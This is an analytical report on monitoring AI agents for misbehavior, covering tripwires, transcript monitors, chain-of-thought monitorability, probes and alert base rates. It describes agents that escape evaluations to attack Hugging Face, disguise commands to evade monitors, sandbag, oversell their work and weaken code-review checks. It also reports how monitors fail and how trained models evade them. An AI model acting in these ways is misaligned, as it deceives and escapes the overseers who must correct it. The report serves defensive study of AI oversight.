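The July agents had a common obstacle in tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Participation on the board also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent. A count of odd behavior would partly have measured how many agents were stuck on unsolved tasks, but the security team could still have used it to decide which runs to examine first.

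To tell whether runs are coordinating or have only met the same obstacle, the operator has to look for information passing between them. Comparing every pair of runs takes a lot of computation, because 10,000 runs form about 50 million pairs. The operator can more easily record which run created each file, folder or account, and then list the other runs that used it. Separate evaluation runs should produce almost no such links. Software that a package store downloads from its usual suppliers doesn't count as a link, because many agents need it and no agent wrote it.

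This method would have had plenty to detect in July, when agents used a shared message board to coordinate their attack, as METR found. A single agent writing a few entries to a store it was allowed to use would hardly have stood out, but many supposedly isolated agents reading one another's entries would have. The method also doesn't depend on the format of the messages. The agents first stored messages in files, but on the second board they put them in folder names, which a search of file contents would have missed. Links between runs would have appeared in both cases, provided the logs recorded which agents created and listed each folder.

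In the AI Security Institute's case, later agents were similarly linked to an earlier one outside the operator's network, by reusing accounts it had left. An operator could look for this by listing outside accounts that appear in more than one run, but may not have the records to do so if the traffic is encrypted or all the agents share a credential.

Fleet-level detection makes sense in principle, and the July records suggest it would have worked there, but little research has tested it. Chu classified the 116 surveyed papers by the part of an agent system they concern and the time over which a threat unfolds, making 144 classifications in total. Only nine of the classifications (6.3%) were for slow or delayed threats to coordination between agents, the surrounding supply chain or governance. Chu considers these threats the most severe in the survey.

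### Tripwires

A tripwire is a planted credential, file or service with no legitimate use, so any contact with it raises an alert. For example, an operator might leave a realistic cloud token in a configuration file. The token belongs to an account with no permissions, and any attempt to use it triggers an alert from the cloud provider's log. Security teams have long used tripwires, also called honeytokens or canaries, against human intruders.

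A tripwire such as a planted token raises few false alarms because nobody's work involves it. A behavioral baseline, by contrast, has to separate harmful runs from harmless ones that look similar, and lowering its threshold to catch more harmful runs also flags more harmless ones. A tripwire also needs no training window, so it works from an agent's first run, and a model update doesn't make it obsolete.

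Decoys still get some harmless contact, because backup programs copy every file and security scanners try every service they can find. Agents probably add to this, since a coding agent may open every file in a project to learn how the project works. An alert that fires whenever a planted file is read could therefore fire often. An attempt to use the token in it is much stronger evidence, because the agent has to take a further step that its task did not require.

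Even that step does not prove intent. The PocketOS agent found a token on the user's machine and used it, apparently to fix a credential problem. If the token had been planted, the alert would have looked the same as one caused by an agent trying to sabotage the company. A prompt injection might also have directed the agent to the token, or a user might have told it to try any credentials it could find. If the agent shares its user's account, the user may have used the token. In all these cases the operator has good reason to investigate immediately, but can't tell from the alert alone which one has occurred.

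OpenAI's plans for its research environments include "deception-based tripwires", though it has published no results from them. The behavior of its agents suggests that planted credentials would have attracted some of them. In May, agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to make changes on the site. In July they collected 14 more, along with a leaked credential for an outside storage service. This evidence is indirect because the credentials were not traps, and the agents found them on the public internet rather than inside OpenAI's network.

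A model that expects tripwires may avoid any credential that looks too convenient or whose name doesn't match those around it. The operator therefore has to make tripwires resemble the real items nearby and keep any list of them where agents can't read it. This is harder when agents can communicate, because one that recognizes a tripwire could warn the others on a message board. But an agent that has to distrust every credential will also have more trouble using the real ones, which helps the operator somewhat.

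Tripwires don't detect harm that an agent does within its assigned access. For example, an agent can leak the customer records it is supposed to be working on without triggering one. An empty log is also ambiguous, because a broken tripwire produces the same log as one that hasn't been triggered. Operators can check by periodically triggering each tripwire on purpose. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work as intended.

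## Models that read an agent's reasoning and actions

A tripwire alert shows that an agent used a planted credential, but not whether a user told it to, which the agent's trajectory often reveals. A model monitor is a language model that reads another model's trajectory and scores it for misbehavior. Unlike a rule or a baseline, it can compare an action with the task the agent received. OpenAI's responders seem not to have made that comparison for the June 27 port sweep.

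### How a model monitor works

The monitoring software first assembles a prompt from the agent's task, its trajectory and a list of prohibited behaviors. In the earlier billing example, the task was to fix a failing test. The trajectory would show the agent reading the reporting service's settings file and later uploading 40 megabytes to a code-hosting site. The list might prohibit using another service's credentials and sending customer data outside the company.

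A label such as "unauthorized access" is ambiguous on its own, so a good prompt defines each behavior, gives examples and lists exceptions, such as a user's explicit approval. The monitor writes a short analysis, then returns a category and a severity. For the billing run, it might return "use of another service's credential" with a severity of 4 out of 5 and cite the supporting steps.

Ordinary software then compares the severity with thresholds. It might page a person for a 4 or 5, put a 2 or 3 in a queue for the next working day and store the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the highest priority level triggers a page to the security team and lower levels trigger less urgent flags. OpenAI monitors for behaviors including deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive actions and attempts to get around safeguards.

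A monitor can judge only what its prompt contains, so it will flag an upload even if the user approved it in a phone call. A very long trajectory may not fit into one prompt. If the software splits it, a file read and the upload that follows may end up in different parts. Omissions are harder to catch than actions. To find out that an agent never ran a test it reported as passing, the monitor has to check the entire trajectory.

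### Before the action or afterwards

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so only a review before the command ran could have stopped it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers this kind of review, called "auto-review". When a tool call needs elevated permissions, a second model examines it first, and the system blocks the call or asks the user to confirm it.

Reviewing only the calls that need elevated permissions keeps the delay bearable. Suppose a run makes 1,000 tool calls and each review takes three seconds. Reviewing every call would add 50 minutes, while reviewing 20 would add one minute. But someone has to decide in advance which calls need elevated permissions. This kind of reviewer would have helped PocketOS only if a request to Railway's API had been classified as needing them.

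Reviewing each action also uses more computing power, because the reviewer needs the earlier steps to understand the current one and may have to reprocess them every time. The reviewer can't see later steps, either. Reading a settings file is harmless in most runs, and in the billing example it looks suspicious only after the upload.

A monitor that works afterwards can process a whole run once, without slowing the agent down, and can analyze how the actions relate to each other. It can't prevent what has already happened, but it can lead someone to stop the rest of the run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring flags concerning activity, which may be later than the action itself. The July agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, so a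 half-hour delay would have left time to prevent most of that spread.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. To limit this, detectors that need little compute check everything and pass suspicious cases to reviewers that need more.

For example, if the cheap detectors added 2% to the cost of a run and a full review added 60%, using both on every run would add 62%. If the detectors flagged 30% of runs and only those were reviewed, the average added cost would be 2 + 0.3 × 60 = 20%. But harmful runs that the detectors missed would never get a full review.

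Even so, 20% is a lot for a company whose main expense is computing. OpenAI has accepted that much for outside customers too. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, extends the monitoring to all external use of that model with tools.

### Monitors with and without the reasoning

An action-only monitor receives the task, the tool calls, their results and the final answer. Adding the agent's chain of thought should help most when an action has both an innocent and a harmful explanation. For example, an agent that edits a failing test may be correcting a mistake in the test or making the test pass without fixing the code.

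In 2025, while training what was then the company's most advanced model, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to catch cheating on coding tasks. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o was very effective when it could read the agent's reasoning, and did much better than a monitor that saw only the actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* later found the same advantage in almost every setting it studied.

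Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. According to the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, an operator can therefore replace a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is about as capable and easier to monitor, but needs more computing power overall.

OpenAI applied the same tests to GPT-6 Astra. Some tests change one thing in the agent's environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must determine whether the change influenced the agent's answer. In others, the monitor must determine which steps the agent took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the agent's code contains a cheat that researchers can verify independently.

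The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears no negative cases.

Monitors with access to the reasoning still did substantially better than action-only monitors. But at most reasoning lengths, Astra's reasoning was less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that saw the full trajectory also did worse on Astra. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty.

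Action-only monitors did better on Astra than on Sol, but only partly because Astra behaved better. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skillfully. Astra did behave better in other tests, where its final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them.

A monitor may be able to detect highly destructive acts from the agent's actions alone. OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted storage system, and a monitor that saw the full trajectory caught every successful attack. A model may also try to mislead its monitor, and Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to do so.

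Actions reveal much less when an agent does a job badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told both models to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring flagged almost none of this, even when nobody had told the models to hide it. On a set of coding tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's deliberate failures. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model didn't know the right one or chose not to give it, so a monitor has to rely on whatever the reasoning reveals.

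### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes for every token of text. Researchers have found that some properties of what the model is processing correspond to patterns in these numbers, which a probe can learn to recognize.

To build a probe, researchers collect examples of harmful and harmless behavior, run the model on them and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. A common form is:

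p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Real lists have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, activations of 1.5 and 0.5 give a sum of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. Activations of 0.2 and 0.6 give a sum of −1.2, and p is about 0.23.

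This takes far less computation than generating the token, so a probe can run continuously. OpenAI uses such classifiers as the first stage of its monitoring. They check every token that a model generates and pass possible problems to reviewers that use more computation, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the sequence of events. The August announcement shows that probes use little enough computation for large-scale use, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the classifiers.

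A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, which makes it attractive if written reasoning becomes less reliable. But it may learn the wrong pattern. If most of the harmful examples in its training data involve hacking, the probe may respond to hacking in general rather than to harm, and would then fire constantly in an evaluation like ExploitGym. A new model also needs a new probe because its activations are different. Probes require access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an API usually has to rely on the vendor to provide them.

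OpenAI doesn't yet treat probes as a replacement for reading the reasoning. Its system card for Astra lists activation-based methods among the alternatives it is still investigating.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

By March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic for misalignment. Most of the remainder came from custom or local setups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model. It received everything the agent had seen and done, along with its chain of thought. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

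The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, calling copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. Some tried to plant instructions for their own users, a kind of reverse prompt injection. After an automated program asked one agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began replying with instructions to delete files. OpenAI regarded this more as extreme confusion than as a serious attempt, though some readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

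OpenAI said it had found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. The sandbagging result is weak evidence, because OpenAI's production monitoring caught so few deliberate failures in the Astra tests six months later. The models and the monitor had changed by then, but nothing suggests that the earlier monitor was better at catching such failures. The sabotage and scheming results are somewhat stronger evidence, since sabotage usually requires actions that leave a trace.

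The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, along with cases they had missed. This is weak evidence of how much it caught overall, because employees report only what they happen to notice. The monitor also got a perfect score on a test with planted sabotage, though OpenAI described the test as easier than real use.

Critics questioned OpenAI's use of its latest model to monitor agents built on similar models, because if an agent began scheming, the monitor might deliberately not report it. OpenAI replied that it runs several monitors on each trajectory, including older models, and that its strongest models currently make the best monitors on balance. This approach is reasonable as long as the main problem is agents that are too eager to finish a task, as OpenAI reported. GPT-4o's success as a monitor in 2025 suggests that a weaker model can also do well if it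 can read the stronger model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that giving a weak monitor more time to reason improves its results.

### Misbehavior in 8,600 coding sessions

OpenAI's figures come from one company's staff. Researchers got a broader estimate by running model monitors, which they called judges, on 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions. Some transcripts came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from the researchers' own work.

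The judges looked for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it gives the user a better impression of its work than the evidence supports. In one session, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each and recorded it as the user's choice. Monitor evasion is when an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission. One agent removed the requirement for a code review, merged its code and then restored the requirement.

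Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. A case counted as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The evasion often came from impatience. Agents described skipping a check as pragmatic, especially when they considered the change small.

The researchers had a model draft detailed instructions for the judges, then edited the draft by hand. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions and compared the results with a small set that people had labeled. The main judge was Claude Opus 5. Whenever it flagged a severe case, a second model from a different company, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued as strongly as it could that nothing was wrong and then decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions.

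These checks were mainly designed to remove false accusations, so they provide much less information about severe cases the judges missed. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules to break. Many other sessions had no review process, so the agents had nothing to evade. The 1.9% rate is therefore a poor estimate for any particular company. A company that requires a review of every change might well see a higher rate, even with the same agents.

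The results also can't show which model behaves best, because people used different models for different work. But both behaviors occurred in ordinary use, rather than in tests designed to provoke them.

### Would monitoring have stopped the July attack?

OpenAI was not running its monitors on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout" (agent run).

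The first claim is plausible because the agents were open in their reasoning. They named the exploits they found, and one wrote of its plan to attack Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized." There was also plenty of time, because more than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI doesn't specify which event would have triggered the page, but several on July 8 and 9 would fit.

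Both claims are retrospective, however. While reviewing the incident, OpenAI improved its monitor specifically to catch the kinds of behavior involved, so the monitor's later success on the same incident is weaker evidence of how well it would catch behavior it wasn't tuned for. A fairer test would run the July 1 version of the monitor on the July transcripts.

Neither claim comes with a false-alarm rate, since OpenAI has not reported how often its monitors flagged agents that stayed within their task. This matters more than usual for ExploitGym because the evaluation asks agents to attack software, so a reviewer could catch most of the dangerous actions by flagging every attack. OpenAI adds that its production filters against cyber misuse would have flagged the agents' output, but those filters would presumably have flagged the assigned work too. To be useful here, a monitor has to distinguish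 an attack on the assigned target from an attack on the package server.

To help, a page would also have had to get a better response than the June 27 alert did. A model monitor might have made a better response more likely, because its report could have quoted an agent discussing the break-in, while a port-sweep alert contains only addresses and times.

The claims are good evidence that unused transcripts contained enough information to stop this attack, but much weaker evidence that transcripts would be enough to stop future ones, particularly if the agents involved write less about what they are doing.

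### Does written reasoning show what drives an action?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why reading the reasoning might work. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high reward. The reward normally depends on the final result, so training shapes the reasoning only according to how much it contributes to that result. A model therefore learns to keep signs of bad intent out of its answers, where they would be penalized, but has no direct reason to keep them out of its reasoning.

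A second reason is that a model may be unable to solve hard problems without writing down the intermediate steps. OpenAI tested this by giving Astra and Sol difficult mathematics problems to solve secretly during a coding task. Neither model could solve them without being detected by the monitor. This is good evidence that complex reasoning still has to appear in the text, though the monitor was told to look for unrelated mathematics.

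Simpler influences can be missing from an agent's reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. A monitor that read only the reasoning had little chance of noticing the influence. Researchers call reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't reflect what produced the answer, even if the model isn't trying to deceive.

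If developers reward or penalize a model's reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while misbehaving just as before. OpenAI has a policy against this but discovered in 2026 that it had accidentally done it in some training runs for released models. One of these models was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had used to monitor its coding agents. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis.

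Anthropic accidentally trained against some of its models' chain of thought (CoT) more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* concludes that there is now somewhat less reason to trust those models' reasoning, and notes that preserving it was not a top priority for the company.

Reasoning can also become unfaithful when nobody grades it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models on coding tasks that contained loopholes and told them not to use the loopholes, but the models learned to cheat anyway. A model trained with a KL penalty wrote unfaithful reasoning while cheating, whereas one trained without the penalty described its cheating openly.

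A KL penalty discourages a model from drifting far from what it would have written before training. For a given passage, the penalty is proportional to ln(p/q), where p is the probability that the model now writes the passage and q is the probability before training. Suppose the original model would openly plan to cheat one time in 1,000. If the trained model does so half the time, the penalty is proportional to ln(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2. If it instead writes an innocent-sounding passage half the time, and the original would have written it a quarter of the time, the penalty is proportional to ln(0.5/0.25), or about 0.7. Cheating earns the same reward either way, so training may favor cheating with innocent-sounding reasoning. This is a likely explanation, but the difference appeared in just two training runs and could have other causes.

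In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By September, it was reporting a substantial decrease in monitorability for Astra. One of its measures is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

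Astra also needs less written reasoning than Sol. The AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra has a 50% success rate on mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol has the same rate on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

OpenAI and Mowshowitz disagree about the cause of the drop. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning and that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. It points out that Astra's controllability rose along with its ability to work without written reasoning, which suggests that both come from greater capability. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mowshowitz replies that the drop is too large for the earlier trend to explain. He notes that OpenAI's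 March research found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, whereas Astra's controllability increased. He also suspects "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more internal processing before it writes anything, although OpenAI believes its effect so far is minimal.

If greater capability fully explains the decline, other developers should see it too as their models improve. If something in Astra's training or design contributed, OpenAI may be able to reverse part of it. Comparing otherwise identical models with and without each suspected cause would help settle this. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

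Customers who receive only summaries of the reasoning have even less information. When the AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

Less revealing reasoning also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, and it may be one. But if Astra's reasoning reveals less, a monitor would flag it less often even if both models behaved equally badly.

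## Base rates, alert volume and the testing of detectors

OpenAI has not said how often its monitors flag harmless runs. When misbehavior is rare, this rate affects a security team's workload more than the share of harmful runs caught does. Even a small error rate among the many harmless runs can produce far more alerts than the misbehavior.

### The base-rate fallacy

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the problem with a medical test. The disease affects one person in 10,000, and the test is right for 99% of people who have it and 99% of people who don't. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do about 10,000 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. Many people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known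 as the base-rate fallacy.

For AI agents, the base rate is the share of all runs that truly contain misbehavior. Precision is the share of alerts that are true. Bayes' rule connects them:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of harmful runs that the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags (the false positive rate).

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful, and its detector flags 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.09%. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the review takes roughly 1,670 hours, or a week's work for 42 people. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the detector would raise about 100 false alerts, and the full review would take 18 hours.

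Catching more of the harmful runs hardly changes this. If the detector with the 1% false positive rate caught all ten, its precision would rise from 0.09% to 0.1%. Axelsson found the same for a small computer network with two intrusions a day among 100,000 events. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, about 2% of its alarms would be true. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor in intrusion detection is the ability to suppress false alarms.

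Overall accuracy is misleading when attacks are so rare. The detector with the 1% false positive rate classifies 99% of runs correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% correctly. The absence of an alarm is also uninformative. Axelsson calculated that an event without an alarm is almost certain to be harmless however many intrusions the detector misses, because intrusions are so rare.

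Alerts are much more reliable when the misbehavior is common. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat coding sessions, and at that base rate the same detector would have a precision of about 64%. A monitor could therefore be useful for finding agents that skip code reviews even if almost all its alerts about sabotage were false.

A false positive rate also means little without its unit. If a rate of 0.01% applies to each tool call, a run with 1,000 calls has about a 9.5% chance of raising at least one false alert, assuming the errors are independent.

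### Combining detectors

A company can send one detector's alerts to a second detector and have people review only the runs that both flag. Suppose the second one also flags 90% of the harmful runs it receives, and 1% of the false alerts. About 8 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. The company saves more than 1,600 hours of review and misses about one more harmful run.

The reduction in false alerts depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. Two model monitors that read the same transcript may both mistake an assigned hacking exercise for a real attack. If the second monitor confirms 30% of the first monitor's false alerts for that reason, about 3,000 remain.

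| Detectors | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1% false positive rate | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1,670 hours |
| One, 0.01% false positive rate | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 18 hours |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 8 | 100 | 7.5% | 18 hours |
| Two, with many shared errors | 8 | 3,000 | 0.27% | 500 hours |

Shared errors also reduce the benefit of letting either detector raise an alert on its own. Two detectors that each miss 10% of harmful runs will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same runs. In that case, the second detector adds false alerts without catching any more harmful runs.

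A transcript monitor and a rule on the cloud provider's identity log probably share fewer errors than two models reading the same text. The operator can check by running both detectors on the same labeled cases and counting how often both fail on the same case. Multiplying their miss rates without this check could make the combination look far better than it is.

### Choosing a threshold

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that a low base rate creates for conventional tools. When hackers are a tiny share of users, acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

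The right threshold depends on how much harm a review can prevent. A review is worth its cost if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the alert is true, H is the harm that a review would prevent in that case, and C is the cost of the review. Suppose ten minutes of an analyst's time costs $15. At a precision of 0.09%, the review is worthwhile only if a true alert would let the company prevent more than about $16,700 of damage. At 8.3%, about $180 is enough. The loss of a production database could easily exceed the higher figure, while an untested change to an internal tool probably would not.

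An agent that can write to production systems should have a lower alert threshold than one that edits documentation. The company should decide how much lower based on the precision of the extra alerts, because these are usually less likely to be true than the alerts it already receives.

H also depends on how fast the action is. For an action as fast as the PocketOS deletion, H is close to zero unless the system can block the command.

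Thresholds based on harm need an agreed scale of harm. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organizations set clear indicators and severity scores for control incidents and for near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Near misses are probably more common than full incidents, so recording them should also give an operator a better idea of its base rate.

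### Alert fatigue

The calculations so far assume that analysts give the ten-thousandth alert as much attention as the first. Axelsson doubted this in 2000. Nobody had yet run experiments on intrusion detection staff, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

SOCs now work with similar or worse false alarm rates. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a typical company's SOC may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, over 51% of them false. Handling them at ten minutes each would take about 70 full-time analysts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, cite a survey of 2,303 security staff in which 51% felt their team was overloaded.

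The 51% figure for false alerts may understate the problem, depending on what counts as false. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly identifies what it was designed to find, but in a situation the organization has decided to accept, such as an authorized scan of its own network. OpenAI's responders appear to have treated the June 27 port sweep this way.

An overloaded team leaves some alerts unread. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and treats it as one sign of alert fatigue. Any estimate of how much misbehavior a company would catch should include this rate. If a detector flags 90% of harmful runs, analysts open half of its alerts, and they recognize 80% of the true alerts they open, the company catches 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%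 of harmful runs.

Tests by CISA show how alert fatigue can weaken the response to an attack. The agency's red team, which attacks organizations with their permission to test their defenses, compromised two organizations. According to the IT vendor Datapath, one SOC received low- and medium-severity EDR alerts about the red team but did not respond, amid thousands of false positives. The other organization isolated the compromised machines within minutes. This is a comparison of only two organizations, and the first also had poor communication between teams, so false positives were probably not the only cause. But a better detection rate would not have helped the first organization, because its sensors had already detected the red team.

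People may also become worse at recognizing true cases when true cases are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) cites studies that found this effect. In the harder condition of the paper's own experiment, 86% of the simulated alerts were false, compared with more than 99.9% in the worked example.

Teams often respond to noise by adding exceptions to their rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how these exceptions accumulate and persist in detection rule sets. Each one may be sensible when someone adds it. For example, a team that kept receiving port-sweep alerts from security evaluations might exclude every machine labeled as an evaluation, and no one would then see an alert like the one on June 27. An expiry date on each exception would at least force someone to reconsider it.

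Companies can also use a language model to screen alerts before people see them, as Hugging Face did. The model is then another detector in the sequence, so the company needs to know how many true alerts the model discards.

### Planted cases, replays and drills

An operator can't measure a detector's miss rate from ordinary use, because nobody knows about the harmful runs the detector missed. The operator needs cases where the right answer is known in advance.

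AI control researchers usually create these cases through control evaluations, in which they instruct a model to attempt something harmful in a test environment and count how often the monitor catches it before it succeeds. In *Simulated Control Evaluations*, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) explain that developers typically run these tests in purpose-built settings, which give only indirect evidence about deployment. A model's opportunities for harm at a real company depend on that company's code, services and tasks, and the test setting may contain nothing like them. Their method aims to test monitors under conditions much closer to deployment.

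An operator can test detectors on real misbehavior by replaying a past incident. The operator feeds the original records through the current detectors and sees which alerts would have fired, and when. The replay should include the delays and gaps in the original logs, because a rule that works on a complete log may fail when records are missing or arrive an hour late.

There are few serious incidents to replay, though, and developers tune their detectors on those same incidents, as OpenAI did after July. A model monitor's training data may also include accounts of a well-known incident. An operator can reduce these problems by reserving some incidents for the final test.

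Planted transcripts and replays don't test the people who receive the alerts. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues similarly, about security assessments in general, that a completed assessment can't establish whether today's defenses and response procedures will work together. An unannounced drill can test the defenses and the response together. The operator stages a harmless imitation of misbehavior in a live system, such as an agent using a planted credential, and records when the alert fires, when someone reads it and what that person decides.

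A drill at OpenAI could have staged a port sweep from an evaluation that was supposed to attack software. If the responders had dismissed the alert, OpenAI would have learned about the weakness before June 27. Some drills should take place on weekends, because OpenAI's main alerts that summer came on weekends.

Someone outside the response team has to know about the drill and be able to end it before responders shut down a working service or call the police. If drills are frequent, staff may also start to assume that any strange alert is another drill.

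### What a clean result proves

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 planted cases in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. A monitor that misses 1% of such cases on average would catch 300 in a row with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Statisticians usually rule out a miss rate only if it would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time, so the test shows, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%.

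If a monitor misses none of n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that it misses no more than 0.1% of cases would therefore take about 3,000 cases without a miss. The same calculation applies to false alarms. To support a claimed false positive rate of 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alert, and would have to be confident that all of them were harmless.

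The cases also have to be independent. If the testers wrote ten scenarios and produced 30 slightly different versions of each, the monitor may catch all the versions of a scenario or miss them all. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as ten cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 26%.

Even with independent cases, the limit applies only to misbehavior that resembles the planted cases. Axelsson described an early example from a large test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defense research agency. Detection rates fell sharply when the testers introduced attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not rise similarly, but Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had not varied the harmless traffic in the same way.

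AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. The researchers kept the tasks and setting the same and changed only the method of generating harmful attempts. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method. The choice of cases can therefore change a monitor's measured miss rate by much more than the statistical uncertainty in a test with 300 cases.

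The accompanying paper, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to evade monitors. A monitor running on GPT-5.4 missed between 0.5% and 20.8% of the attempts, depending on how far the researchers had optimized the model, even though they had developed all the attempts against other monitors. An agent might therefore evade a monitor it has never encountered, so an operator can't rely on keeping the monitor secret. The results also make the perfect test score of OpenAI's coding-agent monitor less reassuring.

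The miss rate in deployment could be higher or lower than 23%, because the harmful attempts in these tests came from models that researchers had instructed or trained to evade monitors, and a real agent might be clumsier or more skillful. Griffin and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a miss rate as evidence about deployment must separately explain why the planted attempts resemble real ones. They consider making that argument convincingly to be an open problem.

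### When a model recognizes the test

Tests of whether an agent will misbehave are less reliable if the agent can recognize them. This matters less in a control evaluation, where testers tell the agent to misbehave and check whether the monitor detects it. But an agent that knows it is acting out a scenario may still behave differently from one pursuing its own goal, for example by planning its sabotage in unusually plain words.

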